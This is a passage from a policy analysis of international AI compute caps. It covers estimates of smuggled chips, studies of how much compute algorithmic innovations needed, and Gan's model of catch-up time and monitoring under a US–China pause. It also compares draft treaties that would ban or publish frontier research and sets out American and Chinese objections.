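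Inspectors would also have to find the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about 200,000 more than ChinaTalk's. The gap between the two estimates is more than twice the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at about 81,000. Inspectors with access to sites and sales records should do better than outside analysts, but they would start with a very uncertain count.

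### How much compute past discoveries needed

If new methods took enormous amounts of compute to discover, a cap would slow the growth of know-how as well as its use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this against past discoveries. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that algorithmic progress could defeat limits on compute.

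The study catalogues 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. All of them were used in the American Llama 3 or the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in the earlier models on which these were based. Where the original papers contained enough information, Barnett estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in each innovation's experiments and the speed of the hardware in operations per second.

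The number of operations needed to develop an innovation and the speed of the hardware required can differ greatly. Developing the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations took negligible operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model.

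Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have fit under a strict cap, whether it limited total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or limited hardware to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably don't slow it much in rival states either.

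The study's caps apply to a single researcher or developer. A national cap of 2.8 million H100s would allow 350,000 times as many chips as a cap of eight. Had both countries been capped at China's present level, their researchers could probably still have made every discovery in the catalogue.

Several gaps in the estimates make discovery look as if it took less compute than it did. The estimates cover only published experiments, so they miss failed attempts and much of the later work that showed a method held up in larger models. They also leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scale. The estimates also err in the other direction, because researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

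Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028 and all 2.8 million roughly ten years later. That is a long extrapolation, and a country runs many experiments at once, so a fixed national cap would start to hinder research sooner.

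The catalogue also contains some evidence that innovations spread. Of the 17 that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The true share from outside may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. But all 12 were in published papers, so they provide little evidence of how fast a method spreads when a company keeps it secret.

### Whether better methods need large scale

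Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured the size of the efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In one set of experiments, researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over the older kind of network, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Even with generous allowances for methods they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than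 a hundredfold gain at small scale.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching to an early form of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, and the gain from each increases with scale.

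The large factors are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so a small error in the trend would change them a lot. The reconstruction also falls short of Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5. It stops at 2023, so it leaves out later advances in reinforcement learning, where models learn from the results of their own attempts. The direct comparisons of LSTMs and transformers are more reliable, and they already show that the gain grows with scale.

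*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar position by sorting major innovations into those that depend on compute and those that don't. Innovations that don't depend on compute help even when hardware is scarce, so chip limits are unlikely to stop progress. But the largest gains often come from the compute-dependent ones. Anthropic goes further and argues that better algorithms make compute more productive but cannot replace it, and that a company with more chips finds more of these algorithms because it can run more experiments.

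Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues are more compatible than they first seem. Inventing the transformer took only eight chips, but most of its value appeared when developers trained much larger models. A cap might not have prevented the invention, but it could have led researchers to consider the transformer a modest improvement.

This affects the earlier example, which assumed that the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's at every scale. Suppose they are three times as efficient on 10 units of compute but only twice as efficient on 2. An equal cap of 2 then gives the leader 4 units of effective compute against the follower's 2, instead of 6 against 2. A low cap would reduce the value of the leader's know-how as well as its hardware.

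The leader would keep that know-how, though, because it learned from runs before the cap which methods work well at large scale. If it left the agreement and switched its chips back on, it could use those methods at once, while a follower that had only ever worked at small scale would still have to find them. A low cap could therefore make the two sides look more equal than they would be if the leader left the agreement.

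Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have trouble recognising and using methods that need scale. This is an inference from past patterns, since nobody has observed a leading AI industry under a fixed limit on compute.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

These studies measure how compute affects research, but not how long a rival would take to overtake a leader that had stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that time under an agreement to pause AI development. The model represents capability as a single number, which is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

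The follower's capability grows in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount each month, written *a* in the simplest version. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap between the two sides each month. If the gap is G, then:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Now the leader halts and the follower does not. At first the gap is wide and diffusion closes it quickly. As the follower gets nearer, there is less left to copy, and it depends more and more on its own research. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, the follower draws level after

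T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

months. Here u compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was getting four times as much from diffusion as from its own research.

Suppose u is 3.9 and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the gap a month. Then T* is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months. At its original speed, the follower would have covered the distance in six months. Instead, it has closed 69 per cent of the gap by then, and the remaining 31 per cent takes another six months.

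In the full version, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI systems become more capable. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The follower starts six months behind and again needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

#### The response window

If both sides agree to pause and the follower secretly continues, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. With an immediate restart, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, whereas nuclear rivals would probably have several years before new tests produced a better weapon.

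In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster. It takes 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would find one begun at the start of the pause before the follower catches up, but not one begun a year later.

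Gan measures monitoring by the average number of accurate findings it would produce per month against a country that was cheating. The rate needed to deter cheating is 0.383 divided by the window in months, where 0.383 reflects how tempting a successful breakout is compared with cooperation. A 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough for deterrence in the model because both countries gain too much from the agreement to risk it at those odds. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a cheat would need a much higher rate.

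Monitoring also costs money, and in Gan's main example neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months. As compute grows, the window falls below this minimum after 18.9 months.

#### A follower with the leader's compute

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but still starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. In this case it relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't fade as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case (12 ÷ 4.4), which is more than either country will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

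This case gives the follower as much hardware as the leader and takes none from the leader. It corresponds to a high equal cap that the follower has managed to fill. A low cap, which would reduce the leader's hardware, requires a separate inference from the model. The follower would have no more chips than before, so it would take about as long as before to catch up with a halted leader. But the leader would have less compute with which to recover after a restart.

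In the simple version of the model, the figures from the worked example imply that if equal hardware made both sides' own research equally fast, diffusion would halve the gap about every five months, though the follower would never quite catch up. If the leader's retained know-how kept its research twice as fast on the same number of chips, the gap would shrink to about a quarter of its original size and stay there. This calculation leaves out the help that more capable AI systems give to research, which would favour the leader.

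#### What the model assumes

Several of the numbers that look like findings are inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Judgement |
| Catch-up time after the leader halts | 12 months | Judgement |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the pace | Assumption |
| Diffusion | 10.6 per cent of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and the catch-up time |
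| Each country's gains, losses and monitoring costs | Chosen for illustration | Assumption |

The two judgements come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Gan chose the rate of diffusion to reproduce the 12 months, so the model cannot confirm that figure. In the simple version, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, raising the lead from four months to eight lowers diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 94 per cent to 58. The 4.4 months, by contrast, is an output of the model, though it depends on the assumed lag and growth of compute.

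The main case also fits poorly with the hardware estimates. Its follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, while China seems to have about a fifth of the compute of the five American companies. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, a fifth would support research at about 45 per cent of the leader's pace. The closest case in the paper has a follower at 42 per cent, which catches up in 7.6 months at the start of the pause, and the agreement lasts only 2.5 months. This comparison suggests that 12 months could be too high, but it does not establish 7.6 months as the right figure, because China may put less of its compute into research or use it less well.

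The model assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes it, which is also debatable. In a simulation where the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and nobody responds, the follower passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The shorter window therefore matters more if a temporary lead is enough to do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, than if only the final result counts.

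Two countries with equal capability have no gap to close, so a country that cheats is ahead at once. For this case, Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds only when the cheating country has a decisive lead. If a decisive lead requires progress equal to the first 12 months of development at full speed, the agreement lasts 12.4 months. If progress equal to the first six months is enough, the agreement cannot start.

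### If a cap stops the growth of compute

Gan's window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. A fixed cap on total computing capacity would stop that growth. Gan does not model such a cap, but finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Setting growth to zero in the same equations gives the last two rows below, which are inferences from the model, not results Gan reports.

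| Case | Window at the start | Window after 24 months | Monitoring needed at the start (findings a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, compute grows | 12 months | 5.7 months | 0.032 |
| Follower has the leader's compute, compute grows | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.087 |
| Main case, compute fixed (inference) | About 15 months | About 15 months | 0.025 |
| Follower has the leader's compute, compute fixed (inference) | About 5.1 months | About 5.1 months | 0.075 |

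With compute fixed, the window is somewhat longer and stops shrinking. In the main case it stays well above the 6.9 months the agreement needs, so growing hardware would no longer end the agreement. For a follower with the leader's compute, the window is 5.1 months, which is still too short at Gan's main monitoring cost. At half that cost, the window would be long enough and would remain so.

A fixed cap would also limit the unused hardware that accumulates during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that such a stockpile could make AI progress very fast once an agreement dissolves.

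A treaty that limited the number of chips instead of total computing capacity would lose some of these benefits, because Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, according to ChinaTalk.

A chip cap by itself also differs from the agreement in Gan's model because it lets research into more capable AI continue, while the agreement stops it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year under a fixed cap, effective compute would grow almost as fast as compute does in the model, which is fourfold a year. Putting this slower growth into Gan's equations for the main case gives a window of about seven months after two years, compared with 5.7 months in the original and 15 months with no growth.

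The calculation is crude because it treats better algorithms as extra chips and holds both sides' capabilities fixed while their methods improve. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress slows when compute stops growing, the window would be longer than seven months. A cap on chips alone would then also restrain know-how to some extent, though nobody has measured by how much.

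## Draft AI agreements: what they do about know-how

A cap on chips alone doesn't restrict research, so anyone drafting an AI agreement has to decide how to handle it. Of two detailed proposals for a deal between the United States and China, one would ban the research that makes AI more capable and the other would have it published.

### Banning the research

The proposed ban comes from Barnett's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades.

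The draft sets the same limits for every party on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It does not limit how many chips a state owns.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
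| Smaller training run | No approval or monitoring |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

Some well-known models already exceed the top limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, so nobody could lawfully train it again.

The cluster rule makes the other limits harder to evade. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size would be useful for research but not for training a leading model.

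States could keep their chips and keep running existing AI systems, so the country with the best models when the treaty took effect would still have them, as the nuclear powers kept their tested warheads. Scher and colleagues still list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and that chance is much of the lead's value if AI would otherwise keep improving quickly.

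Scher and colleagues want to ban research because limits on training would not last without a ban. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once.

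Scher and colleagues want a ban that covers research, as India did in the test ban talks, but for a different reason. They would need it even if all states were equally advanced, because better methods would make the limits ineffective for everyone. The parallel with India is an inference from the two texts. The precedents Scher and colleagues discuss alongside their opening articles are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a protocol against blinding lasers.

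The draft agreements also need wording that spares ordinary science, a problem India faced too. They acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and promise exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars.

The draft gives the United States and China equal standing but puts both above other states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that keeps the list of approved techniques. Other states might join the council later. States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. India might well object to this, as it did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

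### What inspectors could find

Supporters of the test ban argued in 1996 that nobody could police laboratories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help to police AI research, but does not settle which research a treaty should ban. The measures include rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and AI programs that read a company's code and report only suspected violations. The table applies the paper's analysis to four kinds of forbidden work. The last column is a judgement based on the paper, not Scher's own rating.

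| Forbidden work | What might reveal it | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training run over the limit | Thousands of chips, electricity use, sales records | Good |
| New training method in a declared data centre | Code review, resident auditors | Fair, if inspectors see the real code |
| Large experiment in a secret data centre | Whistleblowers, hiring, chip purchases | Uncertain |
| Experiment on eight H100s or fewer | Whistleblowers, interviews, published results | Very poor |

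Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing whether an idea works at large scale takes more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. A research ban would therefore be better at stopping a state from testing new methods at scale than from thinking of them. A state that planned to leave the treaty could collect promising ideas on small clusters and test them at scale after it left.

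Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime might cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. At 10 per cent, ten years of illegal research would achieve what one year does now, if progress were proportional to effort. The guess seems least likely to hold for researchers whose own government secretly employs them.

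A larger problem is that AI systems may be doing much or perhaps all of the research by the time any treaty takes effect. Unlike a weapon designer, such a system never retires, and a state can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Small models are also harder to find than people. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

Some of these inspections have precedents. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. AI companies and governments would have an extra reason to resist inspections, because an inspector who checks whether a training method is on the approved list has to see the method. Scher and colleagues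 admit that verification could leak sensitive information, so even a research ban might spread some know-how.

### Publishing the research

The proposal to publish, called Plan A, is the subject of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

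Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move the chips into data centres where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. They then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both sides at the same time and rate.

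The research would be open to everyone. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the rule roughly as letting anyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) would stay secret, even from the researchers.

Under Plan A, followers could run experiments as well as read the published code, so know-how would spread very fast. The slow Soviet copying of the American bomb suggests that permission to run experiments may matter as much as the code.

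In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that all companies would work under the same compute ceiling, and that middle-sized powers would receive a share of compute for joining. He describes no fixed split of compute between the United States and China. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one. An equal ceiling for companies would not give countries equal amounts of compute. If six American companies and three Chinese ones reached the ceiling, the United States would have twice as much compute as China.

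The ceiling on capability deals with know-how more directly. Suppose it corresponds to 6 units of effective compute. A developer with methods three times as efficient as its rival's would reach it with 2 units of compute, while the rival would need 6. The first developer could use the chips it saved for other work, perhaps running more copies of its model, but the ceiling would still prevent it from building a more capable one.

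Planned Obsolescence favors the idea but acknowledges that companies would in effect have to destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It describes a more limited system, based on outside auditors, as more likely in practice. The dispute over computers for Russia's weapons laboratories supports that view.

The leader's loss would also be permanent, because nobody can take back a published method, even if the chip cap collapses and each side switches its chips back on. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The project's estimate of the chance that Plan A happens at all is only 3 to 15 per cent.

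### Whether open methods help secret projects

Any project that either government had hidden would also have access to published methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent of China's present compute would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents. Alexander reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. This is far longer than the response windows in Gan's model, where the cheating state can use all its chips.

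That estimate depends on how fast methods improve. If they improved threefold a year and the secret project could read about every improvement, after three years its 42,000 chips would do as much work as about 1.1 million chips do today. Plan A would therefore also slow the development of new methods, so that most progress came from adding chips in monitored data centres.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post said this did not go far enough. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the methods, and that governments are better placed than outsiders to run a secret project. Such secrecy would keep dangerous methods from small groups, but not from the two states that the treaty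 most needs to restrain.

A third commenter, who had worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve more slowly as a result. This commenter thought that alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The proposal is close to a plain chip cap, and it relies on Gundlach and colleagues' untested inference that scarce compute slows the search for better methods.

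Openness would not settle what the parties may do with the knowledge. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, discusses a scene from the scenario: a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay objects that states would hardly let a rival disable their data centres, as Plan A would allow, without agreed rules for settling such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that they would welcome better rules, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

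### Unequal caps, end dates and promised steps

A treaty could offset the leader's know-how by giving it a lower compute cap, instead of banning or sharing the know-how. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, a cap of 2 units of compute for the leader and 6 for the follower gives both an effective compute of 6. But once the follower had copied the methods, it would have three times the leader's effective compute. The parties would have to keep adjusting the caps, and they would argue about the figures, because inspectors can measure algorithmic efficiency much less accurately than they can count chips. No published proposal appears to include a cap of this kind.

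The United States planned unequal limits that favoured the leader. Its AI Diffusion Framework capped exports of compute to a middle tier of countries and required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to keep the United States dominant in training leading models. The framework was a national rule, not a treaty, and the Commerce Department rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*).

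An expiry date would assure a follower that an unequal position was temporary. No published proposal for an equal chip cap appears to set one. Scher and colleagues would end their restrictions when conditions allowed, for example years after researchers had solved alignment problems (keeping AI systems to human intentions). The parties could also change the training limits while the treaty was in force, but the Executive Council would act by consensus, so a member that benefited from the restrictions could presumably keep them in place.

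India wanted the nuclear powers to promise further steps by a certain date. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, from confidence-building and transparency to the full agreement, but these stages add restrictions without requiring the leader to give up an existing advantage. Plan A is closer to what India wanted. As the ceiling rose, other countries would get access to the new AI systems and a share of the wealth they created.

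States outside a US–China deal could also build up know-how together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a research partnership of mid-sized powers, which it says could produce leading models. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. An equal cap at China's level would let the European Union triple its compute, but the Union would still need people who knew how to use it.

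| Remedy | Proposal that contains it | The leader's know-how | Who gives up most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on research | Scher and colleagues | Kept, but largely stops growing | The leader, which loses the chance to pull further ahead |
| Open research | Plan A | Passes to everyone | The leader and its companies |
| More chips for the follower | Apparently none | Kept, and offset by hardware | The leader |
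| Fewer chips for others | AI Diffusion Framework | Kept, with a hardware lead added | Importing countries |
| Fixed expiry date | Apparently none | Kept | Depends on who gains during the cap |
| End when conditions allow | Scher and colleagues | Kept until then | Whoever most wants to resume |
| Promised later benefits | Plan A | Shared as the ceiling rises | The leader |
| Joint research by mid-sized states | *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Kept, while others build their own | The partners, which pay for it |

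### American and Chinese objections

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, reject AI arms control altogether. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inventory would record. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.

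The argument works well against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI, but less well against a limit on total computing capacity, which applies whatever the chips are doing. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time and electricity are not suited to inspections or ceilings, but they also want strict export controls on chips, including those already abroad. Like a limit on computing capacity, those controls would require someone to know where the chips are, although an exporter can stop selling without a rival's permission.

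Dodge and Hochberg also argue that past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while states that cheated went on learning. They expect China to do the same with AI, speeding up while everyone else slows down. They fear that only the leader would obey equal limits, while India's fear was that such limits would protect the leader. Their forecast assumes that cheating goes undetected, so better verification would make it less plausible, but small experiments are the hardest to detect.

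Anthropic also wants to preserve the American lead, but would restrict diffusion instead of speeding it up. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying of American companies' innovations. Plan A would make much of that copying lawful.

Chinese officials complain about inequality in terms close to India's. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, calls for "equal rights to develop and use AI", opposes technological monopolies and calls on countries to share AI knowledge. In September 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025)). A year later his colleague Liu Bin warned that AI might "solidify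 or even exacerbate inequality" (Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026)).

An equal right to develop AI fits better with a high cap than a low one, provided that China can buy the chips to reach it. Beijing's recent refusals do not show how it would answer such an offer, because the proposals it rejected did not treat the two countries equally. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Experts quoted in a Chinese state newspaper said that both sides of the American debate about slowing down wanted to preserve American technological dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not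 real conflict*).

Chinese concern about AI's dangers has not led to support for a slowdown either. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slower development, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Days later President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave little detail.

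Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, lists many industries in which China is ahead, and says Beijing probably doesn't feel threatened enough to accept such intrusive inspections. One of the people who wrote Plan A replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If so, the United States may be harder to persuade than China. The opposite happened in the test ban talks, where the United States signed and India refused.
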